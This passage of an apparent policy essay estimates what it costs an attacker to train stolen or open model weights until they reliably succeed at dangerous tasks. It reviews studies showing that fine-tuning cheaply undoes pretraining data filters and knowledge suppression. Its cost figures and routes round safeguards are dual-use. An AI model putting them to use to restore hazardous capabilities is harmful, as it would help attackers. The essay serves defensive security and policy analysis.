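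| Price of one attempt | 10% success rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $0.12 million | $0.64 million | $5.9 million |
| $46 (GLM-5.2) | $32,000 | $175,000 | $1.6 million |
| $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | $820 | $4,500 | $42,000 |

These figures leave out training compute, staff, practice networks and failed runs. They also assume equal success rates across tasks and no lucky guesses.

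Shorter tasks cost far less. At $4.59 per chip-hour, Prime Intellect's run on GLM-5 cost at most 33 cents per attempt, including the training updates. At that price, 690 attempts would cost about $230 and 35,000 would cost about $12,000. But each attempt could use at most about 131,000 tokens, and a network attack may need more than 700 times as many.

The calculation gives a sense of scale, not a forecast. The attempt counts come from models with at most 85 million parameters, trained on puzzles that shared one structure. The $168 is what customers paid for a model that already succeeded every time, so it may be far from what a thief would pay to run a weaker one. At even odds of take-off, training would also fail half the time.

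Mercor's run is a useful check because it involved a large model and varied tasks. Training raised the 397-billion-parameter model's success rate from 16% to 27% on tasks it had not practised. At a 16% success rate, the calculation gives even odds of take-off after about 600 attempts, but one pass through Mercor's training tasks, with 16 attempts at each, takes about 31,000. The small-model figures could therefore greatly understate how many attempts it takes to make a large model reliable on new tasks. Mercor's gain largely carried over when the model used a different set of tools, so an attacker would not have to repeat the training for every new setup.

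The price of one successful run also excludes the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research computing. An attacker who copies a published training method could skip some of those experiments, but probably not the ones needed to make the method work on a new set of tasks.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that plans to publish a model can try to prevent even the rare successes that further training could amplify. One method is to remove dangerous subjects from the original training data so that the model never learns them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about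 the removed subject and roughly as well on other subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the other safeguards.

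The same resistance looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. If the amount of text stayed the same and the cost grew in proportion to the model's size, fine-tuning a model 100 times larger would cost only about $5,000.

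Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering weakened the larger models' predictions about viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. Restoring the lost performance through fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of computing. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions about other proteins, which might not matter to an attacker.

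More precise filters remove dangerous passages from otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. But filtering does not slow later fine-tuning as much as it slows the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a filtered model needed during fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. At one billion parameters, a model trained with individual tokens removed needed only about twice as much as one trained with whole documents removed.

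Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression. While the model learns from the filtered data, it also takes occasional training steps that make it worse at predicting medical text. Their results for models with about one billion parameters were:

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then suppressing the knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens |
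| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing the knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The last method required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is still a tiny amount, which one H100 would process in under a minute by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Catching up on text prediction is also only part of recovery. When the researchers stopped fine-tuning, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one with only documents removed.

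An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the right abstract. Their filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that a person who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help. The risk is greater when a task requires combining many documents that only an expert would understand.

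Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can be a good programmer without knowing much virology, but many of the skills used to find and fix a software flaw also help to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions. If a model already knows the steps of an attack and sometimes executes them correctly, removing a few facts would do little to stop further training from making it more reliable.

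### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems, including how to remove a capability so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore it. Developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Researchers have no settled way to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Most tests use fine-tuning, but an attacker could also merge two models, delete parts of a network or alter its internal signals, and no standard set of tests covers all of these. Researchers also can't yet predict when a model will infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text that a filter let through. Casper and colleagues question whether any defence can impose a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens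 of dollars. They say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would slow an attacker.

### How much risk a leak adds

RAND argues that developers need to invest in security early, and much more than they would by default. Rare success on a dangerous task strengthens this argument, because someone who steals the model can keep it until better methods make the success reliable. Security also takes time to build, so a developer that waits for a high success rate before investing may already have lost the weights.

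The main counterargument is that a leak adds little if attackers can already download a similar model. UK AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It made no special effort to get the best from the open models, so the true gap may be smaller. The open models' safeguards hardly mattered, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and complied when asked again.

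Stolen weights are less valuable when open models trail closed ones by only a short time, since an open model might catch up while the thief is still preparing training tasks. Strong protection against theft would prevent little harm if the closed model is no better than the best open ones.

But the gap between open and closed models can widen when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026. The closed models furthest ahead are also the most worth stealing. The existence of weaker open models is a poor reason to delay securing a leading closed model, even if that model succeeds at a dangerous task only once in a hundred attempts.

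The counterargument is weaker still when a developer uses it to justify an open release. Suppose the best open model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and each new release raises the odds of success by half over the previous best. The sixth release would then succeed 10% of the time and the twelfth 57%, though each developer could correctly say that its own model had added only a modest amount. Comparing a new model with those available a year earlier would show the accumulated change.

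Comparing released versions can also miss a difference in how well models respond to training, like the one Mao and colleagues found between two versions of OLMo. A developer that wants to show its model adds little risk should therefore give its model and the existing ones the same training before comparing them.
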